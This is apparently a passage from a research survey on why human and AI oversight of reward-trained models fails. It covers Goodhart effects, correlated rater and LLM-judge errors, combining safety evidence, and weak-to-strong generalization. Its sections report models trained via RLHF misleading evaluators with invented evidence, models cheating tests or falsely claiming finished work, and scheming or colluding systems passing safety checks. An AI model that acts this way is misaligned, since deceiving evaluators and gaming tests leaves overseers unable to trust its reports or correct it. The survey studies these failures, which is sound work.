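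Even if raters don't prefer mistakes to good work, approving a small share of mistakes can leave a system mostly wrong after training when the task is hard. Suppose raters only approve or reject, and 0.5% of outputs are right, 1% are wrong but approved, and the rest are correctly rejected. If training removes the rejected outputs and keeps the others in proportion, the system will be wrong two thirds of the time. On an easier task, where 40% of the original outputs are right, the same 1% of approved mistakes would leave it wrong only about 2% of the time.

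### A score made of value and error

We can describe this kind of selection with a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the error. Suppose both average zero, are independent of each other and follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected value of an output with score $u$, which in this case is

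$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}\; u.$$

If value and error vary equally, an output that scores 4 has an average value of 2. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of value, the average is 0.8. In both cases the score overstates value on average, but stricter selection still improves the outputs.

This can change if large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

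A high score can come from high value, a large error or some of each. If value and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a score of 10 most likely combines a value near 5 with an error near 5, because a single deviation of 10 is far less likely than two of 5. If errors are heavy-tailed, a high score probably comes from one very large error and an ordinary value. The table shows the average value of outputs that score above a threshold. The last column uses a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which errors ten times as large are roughly a thousand times rarer.

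| Threshold | Average value, normal errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns hold more generally when the errors are independent of value. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails compared with those of value, the average value of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected outputs grows without limit.

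### Why a penalty for drift may not help

The usual penalty for drift from the original model uses KL divergence, measured in nats. To calculate it, developers take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier training has made each output, then average over the trained system's outputs.

With heavy-tailed errors, a system can get a very high average score with hardly any drift. Suppose one response in $t^3$ scores above $t$. Training could leave the system as it was, except that one response in 100,000 now scores a million. The average score rises by 10 points with a drift of about 0.0003 nats, but the system is no more useful than before. If scores were normal with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a drift of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They add that a system can also score well in other ways, so whether training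 produces this outcome depends on how it proceeds.

Light-tailed, independent errors are much less of a problem. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, ideal training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}\, e^{X/\lambda}.$$

The first part of this factor is what the output would get if the score had no errors. Value and error are independent, so favouring large errors does not interfere with favouring high value. The average value therefore keeps rising as the developer weakens the penalty.

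Independence is a demanding condition. It requires errors to be just as large and as common among excellent outputs as among poor ones, which was false of the summaries with invented statistics. Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. In their counterexample, value is normal with standard deviation 1. Raters score outputs correctly unless the value lies between −1 and 1, where they make normal errors with a larger spread than value itself. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to middling outputs, so stricter selection cannot push the average value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1.)

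Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that would get the highest possible score from Starling. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't test independence, which the researchers think fails in practice.

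### Reward models under optimization

Gao and colleagues had already found evidence against independent, light-tailed errors in 2022. Since human labels are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score for the outputs first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed

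$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors would have produced diminishing gains but no decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens because optimization leads to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

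*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much extra data helps by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model that served as the rater. With the best choice of $n$, the improvement in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable improvement by only about a quarter. The pattern also held when random errors reversed a third of the labels.

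These experiments show that a reward model's errors become more common under optimization, but they can't show whether human raters' errors do too. The experiments use a large model as the rater and treat its judgment as the truth, so the rater is never systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real raters may choose an output that only appears to be what they want.

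### Whether training makes people err more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual form of reward learning for language models. The team trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

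The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training. The rate of wrong approvals in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

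| Task | Errors by evaluators, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests. When defending wrong answers, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

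These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the passages were cut so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. The system therefore had little chance of earning reward through correct answers and could only learn to give convincing ones. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

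Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three settings, so we don't know how often the corrected system would mislead people. The original experiment still shows that the same kind of evaluators can become much less accurate when a system is trained against a score that can't detect falsehood. Such scores are likely on tasks too hard for raters to check. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that production systems have learned to mislead people when developers optimized them on user feedback.

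Figures from 2026 show that newer systems also try to present unfinished work as complete. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites company reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates count attempts, and a reviewer might catch most of them. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still easy to catch, but predicts that training on approval will concentrate the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

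### Limiting how strongly the system is selected

One response is to stop optimizing before the errors outweigh the gains. A penalty on drift from the original model does roughly this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like ending training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

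The developer has to know how far the model can safely drift, and that distance can be short. If raters misjudge 1% of ordinary outputs, a drift of 1.6 nats can raise that share to half, and 4.6 nats can raise it to 100%. Best-of-1,000 produces a drift of about 6 nats. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data then allows about 0.7 nats more, roughly enough to double $n$ in best-of-$n$. But their rule assumes that label errors are random, so it does not protect against systematic ones.

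*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, one level of selection is best. But the developer needs some measure of true reward to find that level, and raters who are already misled can't provide it.

Quantilization, the random choice among high-scoring options that Everitt and colleagues analysed, limits selection more directly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the original version by its researcher Jessica Taylor, in which the system picks at random from the highest-scoring share $q$ of the outputs it would ordinarily produce. No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the ordinary outputs. If raters misjudge 1%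 of the ordinary outputs, sampling from the top tenth keeps the misjudged share to at most 10%. Sampling from the top hundredth raises that limit to 100%, so every output sampled could be one the raters misjudged.

This guarantee holds whether errors are heavy-tailed, correlated with value or deliberately placed, but it limits good outputs as much as bad ones. If one ordinary output in ten thousand solves a problem, a system that samples from the top tenth will solve it at most once in a thousand attempts. The limit also weakens when the system makes many decisions. A harmful plan that takes three steps can become a thousand times as likely if the system samples from the top tenth at each step. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of ordinary behaviour.

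If the ordinary behaviour comes from people, the main assumption is that people rarely commit the failures missing from the score. Quantilization is safe only when this holds. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that a score's designer may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for bizarre strategies, but much less so for flattery or overconfident claims, which people often produce.

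Milder versions of the idea have had modest success. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot controller that generated 75 candidate actions. In one condition, always taking the top-scoring action completed 48.7% of tasks safely, while choosing at random with a preference for high scores completed 53.0%. In another condition the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%, and no single setting was best throughout. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of outputs that look unusual for the model. This method assumes that the score is accurate on typical outputs, so it would not penalize a common mistake that raters like.

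### Fresh labels and audits

The developer can keep collecting labels as the system moves, instead of limiting how far it moves. Raters judge the system's latest outputs, and the developer trains a new reward model on those judgments before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d\,\ln k$ to the final true score, where $b$ now comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up across rounds.

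Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors in predicting the raters' scores, but not the raters' own errors. In the example of the medical summaries, raters would see many more summaries with invented statistics in the second round and give them a 10 again. The new reward model would then learn the mistake from thousands of examples instead of a handful. More rounds help only if raters notice a problem once it becomes common. They might notice padded answers, but probably not fabricated evidence.

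The developer could also remeasure the error rate on the induced distribution. Irving notes that we can always observe this distribution by running the trained system, so experts could check a random sample of its outputs at length. Wen and colleagues could measure the rise in errors because their correct answers came from people working without time limits and from extensive program tests.

An audit applies only to the system that produced the sample, so the developer has to repeat it after further training. If the developer keeps training until the system passes, the audit becomes another score to optimize, and the auditors may increasingly misjudge the outputs that pass. An automated check may not carry over from one kind of deception to another. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at recognizing faulty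 programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than chance on their own system. They also point out that developers who check a few examples themselves can be misled in the same way as the raters.

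## Error independence: whether more raters and more checks cancel mistakes

A developer who doubts one rater's judgment can ask ten more people, or have a second AI system check the first. Extra judgments help if they are wrong on different questions than the original judgments. The strongest form of this assumption is error independence, which means that one rater being wrong on a question does not make another more likely to be wrong on it.

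Let $Y$ be the right answer and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ the raters' answers. The raters' errors are independent given the right answer if

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n \mid Y = y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i = x_i \mid Y = y).$$

The formula conditions on the right answer $Y$ because competent raters often agree just by being right. Independence rules out agreement beyond what their accuracy explains. Among questions whose right answer is no, one rater's mistaken yes must not change the probability that the next rater says yes.

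Raters can work separately and still fail this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes causal independence, where no vote influences another, from probabilistic independence. A secret ballot gives us only causal independence, because voters who never meet may have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same flawed method. Similarly, raters who all misunderstand relative risk will misjudge the same medical summaries even if they work alone.

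We could restore independence by looking only at questions where these shared causes are the same. Among summaries that depend on relative risk, we learn nothing new about the next rater from one rater's mistake, since we already expect most of them to be wrong. But the raters are no longer competent on this group of questions, even though they may be right more often than wrong across all questions. They are seldom both competent and independent on the same set of questions.

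### What a majority vote can fix

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The second column of the table meets these conditions. The other two columns keep the average accuracy at 70% but let it vary between questions.

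| Raters | 70% on every question | 85% on four fifths, 10% on the rest | 100% on half, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 68% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 62% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80% | 51% |

In the third column, a large majority is almost always right on four fifths of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest, so adding raters never raises its accuracy above 80%. In the last column, adding raters makes the verdict less accurate. A single rater gets 40% of the hard questions right, while a large majority gets almost none right.

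The last two columns also have the same correlation between any two raters' errors, about 0.43, so average accuracy and correlation together don't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. That depends on how many questions the raters are more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose they were right 75% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones. Their errors would still be correlated, because they would cluster on the hard questions, but a majority vote with enough raters would get both kinds right.

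A weaker assumption than Condorcet's still guarantees that more raters don't hurt. There must be at least as many questions on which raters are 60% accurate as questions on which they are 40% accurate, and the same must hold for every other pair of accuracies equally far from one half. The last column violates this assumption because raters are 40% accurate on half the questions and 60% accurate on none.

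### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If some raters are better than others, their votes should count for more. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' accuracy from their answers alone. The original application was medicine, where several clinicians classify the same patients and nobody knows the true condition. The procedure estimates the right answers from the votes, uses those estimates to work out how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, revises the estimated answers using those error rates, and repeats.

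This can work because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give an explicit formula for yes-or-no questions. They write rater $i$'s accuracy as $(1+\theta_i)/2$, so that $\theta_i$ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of questions on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent given the right answer, then $C_{ij} = \theta_i\theta_j$, and therefore

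$$\theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. The three values of $C$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ann, $\theta^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $\theta = 0.8$ and Ann is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy. Ann's vote gets a weight of 2.20, Ben's 1.39 and Cara's 0.85, so Ben and Cara together narrowly outvote Ann.

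Besides independence, the method needs at least three raters who do better or worse than chance, and an average accuracy above one half. With only two such raters, the labels determine the product $\theta_1\theta_2$ but not the individual values. Average accuracy must exceed one half because swapping the right and wrong answer to every question turns an 80% accurate rater into a 20% accurate one and leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) gives two common alternative assumptions, that every rater is right at least half the time or that one particular rater is. The method also needs far more data when raters are weak. If every rater's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the number of questions in Bonald and Combes's guarantee rises about sixteenfold.

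The method fails when raters share a bias. Take the raters who are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Any two of them agree on 76% of questions, so every $C$ is 0.52, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 86% instead of 70%. Their accuracy would be 86% if the right answers to the hard questions were reversed. The labels are consistent with those reversed answers, which also fit the method's assumptions better. With eleven such raters, a developer using the estimate would expect the majority to be right 99.8% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time.

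The problem also affects judges who give scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores and disagreements between judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

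Averaging can't remove the shared part either. If $k$ judges' errors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the variance only as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators, although averaging cuts their random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores become much more consistent and stay almost as biased.

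Training against a panel of judges makes their shared errors matter more. Suppose each of three judges overrates 5% of ordinary outputs, but all three mistakenly give top marks to only one output in 200. A system that writes 200 outputs has a 63% chance of producing at least one that fools all three, and that output may then be chosen as the best. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of such errors, especially when the models differed before fine-tuning. Some flaws remained exploitable because every model in the group had them.

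### How often language models err together

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so several teams have measured whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

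Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts models for the same reason it attracts students. Still, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. When a model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

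Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine judge models graded free-form answers from other models. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

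Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. If the models had erred independently, with the same error rates on easy and hard items, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

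The Dawid and Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. The human majority may be wrong on ambiguous items, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different test, where the models chose between two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance.

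*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same weakness in a professional subject. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 91%. At least one model was correct on 98% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model to trust.

An obvious remedy is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

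$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Simple classifiers called probes extracted the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, pairing across families raised that rate from 8.4% to 8.9%.

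The formula shows why the benefit is small. Two judges who each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 9.8% of them if $\rho = 0.36$ and 8.2% if $\rho = 0.26$. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each judge's error rate to 15% would lower this to 6.8%. Making judges more accurate can therefore reduce their shared errors more than making them less correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers or assuming independence. They show each judge two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite. If both judges accept both claims on six pairs out of a hundred, they share at least six errors. The method misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as cases where both are right. It also detects few shared errors when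 the judges rarely contradict themselves.

### Whether people share fewer errors

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same data. But the comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer, so models that avoid a common human misconception are marked wrong. Kohli also drew the ten labels from each item's overall distribution instead of tracking individual annotators, so the estimate doesn't measure whether particular people share weaknesses.

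People are likely to share errors too. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues described earlier, less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Averaging ratings within that group would not remove this tendency, whatever its cause. They also point out that raters may interpret a word like "helpful" differently, some as informative and others as emotionally supportive. Raters who share an interpretation the developer didn't intend will give the same unintended answers, and testing each rater for consistency won't reveal the mismatch.

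Training can also make people's errors coincide. After one of the training runs by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved 65% of the wrong answers. If each evaluator had a 65% chance of approving any wrong answer, independently of the others, a majority of eleven evaluators would have approved about 85% of the wrong answers.

### Combining evidence about one system

Independence also matters beyond votes on single questions. Before releasing a new AI system, a company may have to combine many studies into one estimate of how likely the system is to be safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a future in which AI agents do much of this research, and argues that the overall estimate could be badly wrong even if every study is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

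In the paper's example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and a safe system passes each test 90% of the time while a scheming one passes 30% of the time. Each pass triples the odds that the system is safe, so ten independent passes bring them to about 59,000 to one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes each test as often as a safe one. Ten passes then bring the odds to only about ten to one, which leaves about a 9% chance of scheming. Passing another hundred tests based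 on the same theory would hardly change this.

The dependence may come from agents that share weights and training data, from biases common to the human reviewers, or from methods the studies share. Some of it is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. The paper warns that a group of studies can also be dependent when every pair in it is independent. For example, three checks could each fail half the time, with every pair independent, but with the number of failures always odd. All three would then fail together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected under full independence, and comparing them in pairs would not reveal this.

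Dependence between studies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but if an AI agent chooses them, the company must trust its choice. The paper notes that debate and recursive oversight have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, correlated judgments, since debate, for example, breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument. It suggests testing whether AI agents can make good forecasts about events that depend on each other.

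The experiments with judge models make it more plausible that AI models doing safety research would share errors, but nobody has measured how strongly their conclusions depend on each other.

### Whether safety techniques fail together

Companies also combine techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the measures always fail together. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every measure would keep the overall risk at 1% or more, however many measures the company added.

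They examined seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The table shows their answers for four of them. In deceptive alignment, a system pretends to share its developers' goals. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

| Condition | Reward learning from human feedback | Weak-to-strong generalization | Debate | Iterated amplification |
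|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Fails |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Safe |
| Early deceptive alignment | Fails | Fails | Safe | Safe |
| Collusion between AI systems | Safe | Fails | Fails | Safe |
| Emergent misalignment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Safe |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Safe |
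| Dangerous generalization from training | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Reward learning and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven conditions, so using both adds little protection against those five. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. By their analysis, these two techniques share only the risk of dangerous generalization.

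Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For instance, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also give no probabilities, and two techniques that share five unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition. Finally, a misconception shared by the people who supply the feedback could affect every technique that relies on human judgment, but it isn't among the conditions.

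### Where independence is needed

Developers need independent errors, or an accurate model of how the errors depend on each other, mainly when they want to calculate how confident to be. The Dawid and Skene method needs this to estimate accuracy, and a safety assessment needs it to multiply the odds from separate studies. Getting the right answer can require a much weaker assumption. If at most five of eleven raters are wrong on a question, the majority is right, however strongly their errors are correlated. Cross-checking, as Everitt and colleagues analysed it, likewise requires only a limit on the number of corrupt sources.

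Reward learning from pooled labels can tolerate correlated errors as long as raters don't favour the same kind of bad output. If they do, training will produce more of it. Weak-to-strong generalization needs the student's errors to differ from the supervisor's, and Goel and colleagues found larger gains where those errors differed. The danger in recursive oversight is that errors in the subtasks build up on the way to the final answer.

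Debate works only if one debater notices the flaw that decides the question and the judge then recognizes it. Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows how much the first step depends on shared blind spots. Suppose one system misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the weaker system catches 90% of the false claims that the stronger one misses. If the weaker system shares all of the stronger one's errors, it catches none of them, although both are as accurate as before. Two debaters built from the same model are probably closer to the second case. Correlations measured between separate judgments may overstate the problem, because debate trains each debater to search for the other's mistakes, but a debater still can't point out a flaw that it doesn't recognize.

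## Weak-to-strong generalization: errors that a stronger model does not copy

Weak-to-strong generalization succeeds only if the strong model, or student, becomes more accurate than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from.

The labels alone give no reason to expect a student to avoid its supervisor's errors. If 11% of the labels are wrong, a student that always gives the right answer contradicts 11% of its training data, while one that copies the supervisor's mistakes contradicts none of it. With unlimited data and a student flexible enough to learn any pattern, training would produce a copy of the supervisor. Anything that favours the right answers has to come from the student, so weak-to-strong generalization assumes that the student can represent the right answer more easily than the supervisor's pattern of mistakes.

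*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with movie reviews. The supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then only reproduces the rule. Another student might start from a pretrained model's representation of what sentences mean, in which the reviewer's opinion is easier to pick out than the two words. That student can learn to classify a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time as negative, although the rule labels it positive.

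### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment that most later work follows. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the larger model could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels and called that copy's score the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

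$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where each $a$ is a score on the same test. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. In an experiment with images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because its ceiling of 74.9% left a larger gap to recover. PGR also requires correct labels, so researchers can't calculate it for questions that no one can judge.

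The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | PGR from plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
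| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the responses first, which added 10–20 points |

The confidence loss is an extra term in training that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. If a student leans towards "true" on a question the supervisor labelled "false", plain training pushes it towards "false", while the extra term pushes it further towards "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, perhaps because their initial leanings were less reliable.

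The last row of the table is closest to reward learning as developers practise it and has the weakest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people unless researchers find better methods.

Longer training can also make the student less accurate. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bounds for classification relate the student's accuracy to the supervisor's quality and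 suggest that the student should not be trained for too long.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the supervisor's mistakes while keeping their number the same. They used a fixed set of features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of these features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

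| Source of the wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier that uses some of the student's features | Student hardly better than the supervisor |
| Random flips of correct labels | Student much more accurate than the labels |
| Such a classifier, with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the classifier before the flips |

In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. It had no repeated judgments of the same question, but it could average over similar questions, which works much like asking many raters. Averaging removes mistakes unless they follow a pattern that the student can detect, such as a misunderstanding of relative risk.

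In a further test on language tasks, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which the strong model was most or least confident. The labels were equally accurate in every case, but PGR varied greatly. The student learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. A developer therefore can't predict a student's performance from the labels' error rate alone.

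### AI agents that optimize the metric

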